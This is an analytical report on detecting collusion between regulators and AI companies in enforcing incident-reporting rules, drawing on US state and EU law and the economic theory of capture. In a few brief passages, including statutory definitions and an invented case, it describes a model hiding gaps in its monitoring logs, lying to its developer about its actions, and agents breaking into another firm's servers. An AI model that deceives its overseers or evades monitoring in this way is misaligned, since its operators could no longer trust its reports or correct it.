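# Detecting collusion between regulators and AI companies in the enforcement of incident reporting rules

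## What do AI incident reporting rules require, and what counts as collusion in enforcing them?

Incident reporting rules require a company to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong with a product it makes or a plant it runs. Authorities want these reports because companies see failures first and are often the only ones who see them. Airlines, banks, mines and makers of medical devices have been subject to such rules for decades, but the rules for AI are new. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has one reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models and another, now postponed, for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring.

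Incident reporting rules have little effect unless a regulator enforces them, and the regulator may have its own reasons not to. An official who accepts an inadequate report can spare the company a fine and the agency a dispute without the public finding out. Such collusion is hard to detect, partly because several more innocent causes produce the same evidence. The AI rules are also too new to have much of an enforcement record, so most of what is known about detecting collusion comes from older industries.

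In this report, the operator is the company that develops or deploys an AI system and must file incident reports. The regulator is the public body, or an official within it, that receives the reports or enforces the duty to file them. A reportable incident is an event that meets the legal definition of what the operator must report.

### The rules in December 2026

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, binds any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very expensive models pass. In the statute's terms such a company is a "frontier developer", and a "large" one if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident". An event can qualify in four ways:

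- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.
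- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The threshold for reporting is high. On the natural reading, if a model breaks into another firm's servers and does $10 million of damage but hurts nobody, the incident is reportable only if the model also deceived its own developer in a way the rules specify. This gap became a practical matter in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

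New York and Illinois copied the definition almost word for word but changed the deadlines, recipients and fines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois sets no later date for incident reporting, so that duty starts when the act takes effect.

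The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, instead uses the term "serious incident" for an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition has no 50-person threshold, but it requires that one of these outcomes has occurred, so a model that merely deceives its developer may be reportable under California's law but not the EU's. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for these reports, depending on the harm.

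Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 73 will so have little to apply to before December 2027.

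| Rule and start | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, 1 Jan 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery* | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General | $1M per violation; large developers only | Reports exempt from records requests; anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, 1 Jan 2027 | Same definition | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief* | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General | $1M, then $3M; large developers only | Same exemption; annual report from 2028 |
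| Illinois SB 315, 1 Jan 2027 | Same definition | 72 hours from reasonable belief* | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Attorney General | $1M, then $3M; large developers only | Same exemption; first annual report by 1 Jan 2029 |
| EU Article 55, Aug 2025 (fines from Aug 2026) | Serious incident, model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | European Commission | 3% of world turnover or €15M, whichever is higher | Confidentiality rules; no duty to publish single reports |
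| EU Article 73, in practice Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 | Serious incident, high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | National authorities | Member states set it | As for Article 55 |

All three states require AI companies to report an incident within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

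The United States appears to have no general federal duty to report AI incidents, though there are narrow exceptions, such as a federal order on crashes of automated vehicles. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026), the Governor of California contrasted the state's plans with "the voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington". He is a political opponent of the administration, but the description is accurate. The same announcement recommends that California expand incident reporting and acquire the power to order an emergency shutdown of a model, but neither recommendation is law yet.

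A future federal reporting duty could also stop California from receiving reports. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to be sent to California. New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause but requires operators to send the state a copy at the same time.

### One incident, from discovery to a possible fine

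In an invented case, an operator uses an unreleased model for its own engineering work. On day 0, an engineer notices gaps in the monitoring logs. On day 9, her team establishes that the model created the gaps and gave false accounts of what it had been doing. On day 20, the legal department concludes that this is probably a critical safety incident, though nobody has been harmed. Enforcement can weaken at five decisions between the engineer's discovery and a fine. These decisions are called the points of discretion.

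The operator is the first to decide whether the event qualifies. Only the deception branch of the definition fits, and it applies only if the model's conduct "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a test on which two competent lawyers could disagree. If the operator decides the event does not qualify, it files nothing, and the regulator may never learn that there was a question. SB 53 requires a report to explain why an incident qualifies, but no provision requires an operator to record why a borderline event did not. The regulator exercises its discretion indirectly, through the guidance it issues, or later, in how it responds when it hears of an unreported event from someone else.

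If the event qualifies, the deadline depends on when the clock starts. California's fifteen days run from "discovering" the incident. In the invented case, the deadline could be day 15, day 24 or day 35, depending on whether discovery happened when the engineer saw the gaps, when her team explained them or when the lawyers classified them. The New York and Illinois wording leaves less room for interpretation because the 72 hours also run from the moment the operator knows facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". The findings of day 9 would probably meet that test, which makes the report due on day 12. Emails and logs can later establish what the team knew on day 9, whereas a legal conclusion is easier to postpone. A regulator that receives the report on day 23 still has to decide whether to act on the delay.

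Once a report arrives, the regulator decides whether to investigate. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, "shall review" reports from operators and "may review" those from members of the public. The statute doesn't define a review, set a deadline for one or give a criterion for going further. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

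How easily a regulator can drop a report also depends on who else reads it. In California, only the Attorney General can sue, but reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may, but need not, pass them to other state agencies. New York's office must at least consider sending them to the Attorney General. In Illinois, the operator files with the emergency agency and the Attorney General at the same time, and SB 315 requires both to review the report. Quietly dropping a report therefore requires one office to go along in California and two in Illinois.

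Large operators must also send the regulator summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In the invented case, such a summary might contain the first hint of trouble. Summaries are due every three months by default. In California, an operator can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office in writing, but in New York and Illinois the regulator must agree to the change.

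If the review finds that the operator reported late, someone must decide whether to penalise it. California's penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a large developer, compared with 3 percent or more under Article 55 in Europe. Frontier developers below the threshold must also report incidents, but the civil penalty does not apply to them. None of the three state laws lets a private citizen sue an operator for failing to report an incident, so if the Attorney General does not act, the operator is not fined.

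The last of the five decisions is what to publish, and the law has already settled much of it in favour of confidentiality. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, which citizens and journalists use to request state documents. The legislature's stated reason is that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the reports may still be shared with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

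From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce a parallel report on disclosures by employees. Both reports go to the Legislature and the Governor. The statute does not separately require the agencies to publish them, and they must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, an operator's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The incident report may show how many incidents the Office reviewed, but the law does not require the Office to state how many reports came late, how many reviews led to an investigation or which operators filed nothing. In New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor of New York's act credits it with wider access to incident reports, but the final text gives that access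 to other government bodies and keeps the exemption from records requests.

### Capture and collusion

Regulatory capture is industry influence that leads a public authority to act against the public interest and for the industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), added that this diversion from the public interest must be consistent or repeated and must result from the industry's own intent and action. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande applied the idea to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The resulting test is whether industry influence caused an outcome against the public interest.

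Company influence and weak enforcement can each occur without the other. An operator that teaches the Office of Emergency Services to read a model's logs influences the agency in a way that benefits the public. An agency that loses half its staff during a hiring freeze may build up a backlog of reports without any company being involved.

People also disagree about what the public interest is, which makes the outcome part hard to judge in debates over what AI law should contain. It is a little easier to judge in enforcement, because the legislature has already set what operators must report and by when, and an official who knowingly lets operators break those rules has departed from a written standard. Relying on that standard has a drawback, because industry may have shaped the definition of what must be reported. An official who faithfully applies a weak definition is not part of any capture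 in enforcement, though the law may be captured.

Collusion is the form of capture in which regulator and operator both gain from weak enforcement and act on that shared interest, by agreement or by tacit understanding. It does not require a bribe or even a conversation. An official may hope for a job at the operator, or an agency may have praised the operator's safety plan last year and prefer not to see it fail in public. If the operator understands this and files its incident reports accordingly, the two are colluding. Collusion does not include what the legal scholar James Kwak has called cultural capture, in which an official sincerely comes to share the industry's outlook. That official may close the same files as a colluding one, but gains nothing by it and has no understanding with the operator.

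An outcome alone cannot prove collusion, because weak enforcement looks much the same whatever caused it. In an invented example, an observer starts with a 10 percent probability that a regulator and an operator are colluding. A year without penalties has a 95 percent chance of occurring if they are and an 80 percent chance if they are not. After such a year, the probability of collusion is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.72), or about 12 percent. The observer then finds a file in which an official noted that an event was reportable but closed the case without giving a reason. If such a file is eight times as likely under collusion, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability rises to about 51 percent. The file accounts for nearly all of the increase because honest causes rarely produce such a file but often produce a year without penalties.

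### Four rival explanations

Besides collusion, the causes of weak enforcement are a narrow law, a lack of staff or skill, concealment by the operator alone, and an openly chosen cooperative policy. Each has at least one observation that would help distinguish it from collusion.

If the law is narrow and the event falls outside its definition, the regulator was right not to act. Comparing how another regulator treats the same facts under the same wording can test this, and from January 2027 an unusually clean comparison will be possible. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonised and expects developers to run their systems in all three states, so one event will often fall to three regulators under nearly the same definition. If New York and Illinois treat the event as reportable while California accepts the operator's failure to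 report it, the wording of the law does not explain the difference. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the reports are exempt from records requests in all three states, but a legislative committee with access to the files could.

In the first years, lack of staff or skill is probably the main explanation to rule out before attributing weak enforcement to collusion. Few people can judge from a short written statement whether a model's deception raised the risk of catastrophe, and the companies compete to hire them. *Trust but Verify*'s list of contributors suggests how small this group is. Since finishing their work on it, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. None of these moves suggests misconduct, and none fits the strict definition of the revolving door, which is the movement of staff between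 a regulator and the companies it oversees.

Incapacity and collusion would produce different patterns of leniency. An overloaded agency misses problems at all operators, and it should miss fewer after it hires more staff. Collusion is more likely to favor particular operators or involve particular officials, and a larger budget does not stop it. The RAISE Act funds its new office by charging large operators a pro rata share of the office's costs. This makes the regulator financially dependent on the companies it oversees, but the charge is compulsory, so no operator can withhold it to punish a strict official.

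If the operator alone conceals an incident, the regulator is among those deceived. The useful evidence is the dated material in the regulator's own files, which shows what officials knew and when. If an employee or a member of the public described the event to the agency months before it became public, and someone there read the message and did nothing, the operator's concealment no longer explains the agency's silence. But an unopened tip could reflect understaffing just as easily as collusion, because all three state laws make review of public reports optional.

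The last alternative explanation to collusion is a cooperative policy, in which the regulator is deliberately and openly lenient. The evidence for this is a written rule that predates the case. A regulator might announce, for example, that it will not seek penalties for late reports in the first year, provided operators file complete accounts and correct the fault. If it then forgives a late report on those terms, it is following its policy. The explanation does not hold if the regulator forgives one operator on terms that nobody else could have known about, or writes the policy afterward.

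These causes can also combine. An operator may conceal more because it knows the agency is understaffed, and the agency may be understaffed because industry lobbied against its budget. Finding one of these causes therefore does not rule out collusion.

### Why cooperation can be legitimate

A regulator can be friendly to AI companies without colluding with them. Incident reporting depends on people telling an authority things it could not easily find out, and if every report brings a penalty, engineers will learn to call incidents something else. A regulator that forgives prompt and honest reports may impose fewer fines but learn more about incidents. While AI systems change as fast as they do now, that knowledge may well be worth more than the fines.

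As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe it, SB 53 relies on frontier companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. The law also gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. Its purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, so a low number of fines in 2026 would be consistent with the law working as intended.

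*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) is the classic case for starting with persuasion and escalating to punishment only when persuasion fails. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the conditions under which cooperation grows also favour capture and corruption. The regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly, the official has discretion, and each side learns what the other will tolerate. As part of their remedy, they proposed bringing public interest groups into the relationship and giving them the same information as the regulator. California's exemption from records requests closes the most obvious way for those groups to get that information.

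Whether leniency is legitimate depends less on how much of it there is than on whether the regulator states its terms in advance, gives every operator the same terms, and becomes stricter when an operator abuses them. The regulator must also have some way to detect abuse, and for incidents California's arrangement looks weak in this respect. The Office of Emergency Services sees what operators send it and what employees and members of the public volunteer, but SB 53 provides no count of the same events that neither the operator nor the regulator controls. Even the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 test compliance with that act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, not with the separate section that contains the duty to report incidents.

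## Why would a regulator and a firm both gain from an unreported incident?

Economists have tried to explain why an official whose job is to catch violations might not act on a damaging incident report. They ask what the firm would lose if she acted, and how some of what it saves through her silence could reach her. Their models deal with procurement, electricity and policing, but most of the reasoning carries over to AI incidents. The main exception is that the official in these models sees the evidence, and with AI she often won't.

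### Principal, supervisor and agent

The economist Jean Tirole built the basic model. A principal wants work done, an agent (a person or company, not software) does it, and a supervisor watches the agent because the principal lacks the time or knowledge to do so. Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) gives examples ranging from a manager, a foreman and a worker to a government, its defence department and a contractor. For incident reports, the principal is the legislature, the supervisor is the regulator and the agent is the operator.

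Suppose first that the principal can see everything that passes between the supervisor and the agent. It can then pay the supervisor the same salary whatever she reports. She gains nothing by lying, so she tells the truth, and the principal can reward or punish the agent as if it had watched the work itself.

If the agent can do the supervisor favours that the principal cannot see, a fixed salary no longer keeps her honest, because she loses nothing by staying quiet and the agent will reward her silence. In Tirole's example, a production engineer samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces. If the worker's pay depends on that number, they gain most by agreeing on a low number and sharing the benefit. In the extreme case, where the principal sees only that the pieces arrived and the engineer can always under-report, her reports are worthless and the principal would do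 better not to employ her.

In Tirole's 1986 article, the supervisor either finds proof about the agent or finds nothing. She can show proof, or hide it and claim to have found nothing, but she cannot forge it. This makes the principal's problem easier, because a report that comes with proof must be true and the principal can safely pay for it. It also means the agent will bribe her only to hide damaging proof. An operator would have reason to bribe an official who holds a log showing that a model disabled its own monitoring, but not one whose log clears the operator.

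No court would enforce such a bargain, but Tirole explains that it can hold because the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, and either can stop doing favours if the other lets it down. Few companies train models large enough to fall under the state laws, so the same people are likely to deal with each other for years. The firm can also check more easily than the legislature whether the regulator has kept its word, because the firm knows roughly what the regulator saw. A firm that files a damaging report in March and has heard nothing by September can infer that the regulator is keeping quiet, but a legislator can't infer this from an anonymised annual total.

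### The cost of a covert favour

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied this model to a monopoly, the agency that regulates it and the Congress that relies on the agency for information. Their 1988 working paper of the same title contains the derivation. The firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which. The agency may find proof of the true costs; otherwise it learns nothing. If Congress knows that costs are low, it can pay the firm just enough to cover them. If it doesn't know, a low-cost firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one and keep the difference, which economists call a rent. The low-cost firm loses this rent if the agency reveals the proof. A high-cost firm earns no rent either way, so it has no reason to pay for silence.

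Laffont and Tirole then assumed that covert favours are wasteful. To give the agency something worth $1, the firm must spend $(1 + λ), where λ is greater than zero. A bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, and an official would rather have cash than a dinner that cost the same amount. She may also dislike acting against the public she serves, which makes her more expensive to persuade. Congress can prevent collusion if

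(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ R

where s₁ is the agency's income when it proves that costs are low, s₀ its income when it reports finding nothing, and R the firm's rent. The left side is what the firm would have to spend to compensate the agency for giving up its reward. When that is at least as much as the rent, buying silence doesn't pay.

Congress can meet this condition by raising the reward, which costs public money, or by reducing the rent. Reducing the rent means letting the firm keep less of what it saves by cutting costs, so the firm makes less effort to cut them. Laffont and Tirole found that Congress should both reward disclosure and reduce the rent. Starting from the arrangement that would be best without collusion, a small cut in the rent does almost no harm, because small changes near an optimum matter little, but it lowers the reward that Congress has to pay.

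If Congress gets this right, officials and firms exchange no favours. The possibility of collusion is still costly, because Congress has to pay the rewards and accept the weaker incentives that prevent it. This is why Laffont and Tirole called observed collusion only the "tip of the iceberg". A regulator's clean record may therefore mean that its officials are honest, or that the legislature has left them few favours worth selling, for example by fixing deadlines that they cannot extend.

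For incident reports, lowering the stakes means reducing the harm an operator suffers from reporting honestly. California's exemption of reports from records requests does this to some extent, since an operator that fears less publicity has less reason to want a report buried. But the exemption also makes it harder for outsiders to discover that an official has buried a report, so it could increase or reduce collusion overall. Penalties for having an incident give operators more reason to hide it, while penalties for concealment give them less.

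### When silence does not pay

A simple condition combines these considerations. Suppose an official holds a report that would hurt the operator if she forwarded it to the enforcer. Let G be the operator's gain from her silence, after allowing for its own risk of being caught, and let k be the share of G that can reach her as a benefit. In Laffont and Tirole's notation, k is 1/(1 + λ), but λ here excludes the risk of punishment, which the condition counts separately. If she forwards the report, she receives s, which could be a bonus, a better chance of promotion or credit for good work. If she buries it, there is a probability p that someone exposes her and she loses L.

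The operator will spend at most G on her silence, so she can receive at most kG. Her expected loss from exposure is pL. Burying the report is therefore worth at most kG − pL to her, and forwarding it is worth s. Silence does not pay when

s + pL ≥ kG

Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is $5 million, k is 0.1, p is 0.05 and L is $2 million. The official can receive at most $500,000, and her expected loss is $100,000, so the reward for forwarding the report must be at least $400,000. With no reward, the chance of exposure must rise to 0.25. The table starts from a reward of zero and shows the change in each quantity that would be enough by itself.

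| Quantity | Invented starting value | Value at which silence stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for forwarding the report, s | $0 | $400,000 |
| Chance of exposure, p | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Official's loss if exposed, L | $2 million | $10 million |
| Operator's gain from silence, G | $5 million | $1 million |
| Share that reaches the official, k | 0.1 | 0.02 |

A public agency is unlikely to pay an official $400,000 for passing on a file, and few officials have $10 million to lose. Changing G, k or p is more realistic, and smaller changes can work together. For example, halving G to $2.5 million and raising p to 0.125 would also satisfy the condition.

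If the condition fails, collusion is possible but not certain. In the example, the official needs a favour worth more than $100,000 to cover her risk. Providing one costs the operator about $1 million, and her silence saves it $5 million, which leaves about $4 million to bargain over. She may still refuse on principle, or because she relies on her own estimate of p, the probability of exposure, which may be much too high.

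Fines would probably be a small part of G in California. An operator could lose far more if a report delayed the release of a model or alarmed customers and investors. A legislature that wanted to reduce G would have to focus mainly on those effects, and it controls only some of them.

### Shared interests without a payment

Laffont and Tirole thought that monetary bribes were possible but uncommon, and that other kinds of influence were more pervasive. Tirole's explanation is that money leaves evidence. If a contractor hires an official who once supervised it, everyone can see the favour, but the contractor can say it hired her for her talent, which may be true.

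The hope of a job is the simplest case. Laffont and Tirole quoted J. Ronald Fox, a former US Assistant Secretary of Defense, who warned that military officers who controlled contractors too firmly might damage their chances of a second career. This can happen without any contractor making an offer. If an operator needs people with an official's skills anyway, hiring her costs it almost nothing, and her gain is limited by the value of the job rather than by one-tenth of G. Suppose the job is worth $1 million more to her than staying in government. With L still at $2 million and no reward for forwarding the report, the chance of exposure would have to be 0.5 to deter her. But an official can also show a future employer how good she is by being strict, so theory alone doesn't settle whether the prospect of an industry job makes officials stricter or more lenient.

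An agency's budget can also create a shared interest. Laffont and Tirole pointed out that an industry can influence an agency through elected officials, using campaign contributions and the votes of employees and of the towns where plants are located. Fees give a firm more direct influence if it can withhold them or move to another regulator. New York's compulsory charge on large operators avoids this problem, but few operators pay it. If one leaves, the others presumably pay more, and an agency head may not want to justify the increase to them.

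A regulator may also gain the firm's continued help. An official who wants to understand a model's logs may have to ask the operator's engineers, who can answer the same afternoon or take three weeks. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models of influence through information and coercive pressure, along with the three-tier model and the revolving door. Influence through information can be hard to classify because an official who accepts a one-sided account may have been misled by the operator. The official is colluding if they know the account is one-sided and accept it to keep the engineers friendly.

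A government concerned with national competitiveness may fear that a publicised incident would set its AI companies back against foreign rivals. An official who shares that concern, or whose minister does, gains from silence even if the operator gives her nothing. This is a problem for the remedies above, which rely on a principal who wants to know the truth. Laffont and Tirole admitted that a benevolent Congress is an oversimplification, and suggested that the "agency" in their model could also stand for a regulator together with the legislators on its oversight committee, with the rest of the legislature as the principal. On that reading, a reward for disclosure has to come from outside the group that wants silence. But if the government states openly that it will go easy on domestic companies, its leniency may be unwise, but it is a cooperative policy rather than collusion.

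Laffont and Tirole also found that pressure from several interest groups can add up instead of cancelling out. In one version of their model, environmentalists want a monopoly to produce less because its output pollutes. Congress sets lower output when it is uninformed, so the environmentalists benefit when the agency hides its proof. The firm benefits too, and its rent rises as the environmentalists become more powerful. Groups that want the truth reported have no influence in this model because groups can pay the agency only to withhold information. The parallel for AI would be an operator that wants to protect a product launch and a ministry that wants to protect a national industry, since each would have its own reasons to leave an incident report unread.

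### Fear of criticism

An official may also go easy on a firm to avoid looking incompetent. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled public-spirited officials who make decisions partly to keep interest groups quiet and hide their own mistakes.

Leaver's working paper of the same title (2007) describes a regulator who must choose whether to be tough or generous with a firm. The right choice is to be tough if the firm's costs are low and generous if they are high. The firm knows its costs, but the regulator has only an imperfect indication of them, which is more accurate if the regulator is able. The firm announces that it will publicise any mistaken tough decision and keep quiet about everything else, including mistakes in its favour. Fellow professionals and future employers then judge the regulator by what they have heard.

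An able regulator follows her information because she has little to fear from a tough decision. A less able one knows that a tough decision may expose her lack of ability and that a generous one will not. But if she were always generous, observers would take any tough decision as a sign of ability, and she would be tempted to make one. In equilibrium, she therefore sometimes follows her information and is sometimes generous regardless of it. This makes regulators too generous overall, and the bias grows as they care more about their reputation relative to doing the job well.

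Leaver tested the model on US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, its commission can open a review and cut prices, but the utility would prefer it to do nothing. If commissioners fear criticism, longer terms should lead them to open more reviews, because their next job is further off. If firms bribe commissioners and find it cheaper to bribe those who serve longer, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews. Leaver found that when costs were falling, commissions with longer terms opened more reviews. In the working paper, an extra year in office was associated with the average household saving roughly $20 a year.

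Leaver rejected the capture hypothesis based on her data, but only a narrow version of it, in which long terms of office make regulators cheaper to bribe. She also noted that legislation had by then largely stopped regulators from moving into industry jobs. Her result is therefore good evidence that fear of criticism can weaken enforcement, but much weaker evidence against collusion in an industry that hires its former regulators.

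With incident reports, the criticism a regulator fears may be that the incident happened under its supervision. Leaver did not model this, but her reasoning extends to it. If an agency accepted an operator's risk summaries in spring and receives a report of a serious incident in autumn, people will ask what it missed, and both the agency and the operator would be more comfortable if the event turned out to be minor. Fear of blame can also discourage silence, because the criticism will be much worse if the same failure later kills someone and a journalist finds the earlier report in the agency's files. It should therefore favour silence mostly about near misses and incidents that seem unlikely to happen again.

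Leaver presented minimal squawk behaviour, in which an official is lenient to avoid criticism from a firm, as an alternative to capture, but it can still amount to collusion. If the firm holds back its criticism in return for leniency and the official understands this, they are colluding, because both gain from weak enforcement and act on a tacit understanding. An official who is lenient only out of timidity is not colluding, because no such understanding exists.

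The two theories also suggest different terms of employment for officials. Tirole's reasoning supports short relationships between officials and the firms they supervise, so that favours have no time to accumulate, while Leaver's supports long terms of office. An agency could in principle do both by keeping its officials for many years and moving them between operators, though with so few operators they would soon return to ones they had already supervised.

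### Paying officials enough to be honest

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, approached the problem through the official's salary. If she earns more than she could elsewhere, she has something to lose. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, sets up the argument with a wage w, an outside wage v that the official falls back on if someone detects her, a bribe b and a probability of detection p. An honest official receives w. A corrupt one receives v with probability p, and w + b otherwise. Honesty pays when

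w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p

The required premium over the outside wage rises steeply as detection becomes less likely. With an invented bribe of $500,000 and a 5 percent chance of detection, the premium must total $9.5 million over the rest of the official's career. (This is a little less than the $10 million in the table above because here an official who is caught does not keep the bribe.) With a 25 percent chance, $1.5 million is enough. Spread over twenty remaining years without interest, these premiums come to $475,000 and $75,000 a year.

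Such salaries are expensive, so Becker and Stigler proposed recovering the cost by charging recruits an entrance fee, according to the study notes *Law Enforcement Malfeasance And The Compensation Of Enforcers* (2016). The fee acts as a bond that officials earn back through years of honest service. A state agency would struggle to recruit machine-learning engineers if it charged them to join.

This argument also has a more basic problem in AI, because it assumes that dismissal hurts, which requires an official's government wage, w, to be higher than her outside wage, v. A specialist who could earn several times her government salary at an AI company might be richer after losing her job. The threat then has to come from something else, such as prosecution, the loss of a pension or a scandal that makes her unemployable in the industry as well. A 20 percent raise may help the agency keep her,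 but it will not make dismissal a deterrent if the outside wage is still higher.

Becker and Stigler also proposed letting private enforcers pursue offenders and keep the fines, so s in the condition above would equal the fine. An enforcer who can collect $5 million by proving a violation will not accept less to ignore it, and the offender has no reason to offer more. Landes and Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that private enforcement is clearly preferable in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed, and that the existing division between public and private enforcers may be close to the best one. An enforcer who keeps the fines also has a reason to invent violations, a serious drawback when the offence depends on a technical judgement. Rewards for employees who report their employers apply a similar idea inside the firm.

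### What if the official never sees the evidence?

In most of these models, the official already has the evidence and could show it to others. With AI incidents, at least one of these is often untrue.

Logs can establish that a model gave a false account of its actions. Even with the logs, whether the deception meets SB 53's test of increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement, and an official can slant that judgement without hiding any evidence. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort) studies supervisors with this kind of soft information and finds that the cost of colluding depends on the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervision and the supervisor's attitude to risk. The k in the simple condition would then no longer be fixed. Lowering the operator's stake might also change k, so halving G need not halve the reward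 that the official requires. Soft evidence also makes it riskier to reward disclosure, because an official who earns a bonus for each incident may start to classify too many events as incidents.

The larger problem is that the operator usually holds the logs and decides whether to file. If it files nothing and nobody else reports the incident, the official has nothing to sell, and s, k and L are irrelevant. The operator only compares what it would lose by reporting with the risk of being found out.

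Suppose, again with invented figures, that reporting an incident would cost the operator $5 million, and that being caught hiding it would cost $5 million plus a fine. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above about 83 percent. With the $3 million maximum that New York and Illinois set for repeat violations, the threshold is about 63 percent. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, which sets the fines for providers of general-purpose models, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million, so a chance of discovery just under 2 percent would be enough to make reporting cheaper. These figures assume the maximum fine and ignore the damage that a cover-up does to a company's reputation, which may well be larger than any of the American fines. Even so, they suggest that an operator in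 California may often find it worthwhile to hide an incident without any help from the regulator.

The official can still help the firm by not looking for incidents. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring before she has found anything. They showed that the principal can ignore this possibility when monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. That result offers little reassurance here, because reading a frontier model's logs takes scarce specialists and the operator's cooperation, and so is probably expensive.

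An official who hears a rumour of an incident and decides not to ask for the logs leaves no suppressed report for an investigator to find. She can also truthfully say that she knew of no reportable incident. In California she would probably not have broken a rule, because SB 53 describes the duty to review reports so loosely.

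## What have investigators found in aviation, offshore drilling and medical devices?

Inspectors general, congressional committees and journalists have documented several cases in which a regulator knew of a safety problem, or could have known, and did little about it. Four American cases are detailed enough to compare with the theory. Two involve the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers, and the other two involve the agencies that oversaw offshore drilling and medical devices. They range from an inspector who knowingly let an airline break a safety rule to a reporting exemption that may have involved no wrongdoing. The investigators did not report that any official was convicted of selling a decision.

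### Southwest Airlines and the overdue inspections

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check the fuselages of older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights. On 14 March 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered it had broken this order, and told the FAA the next day.

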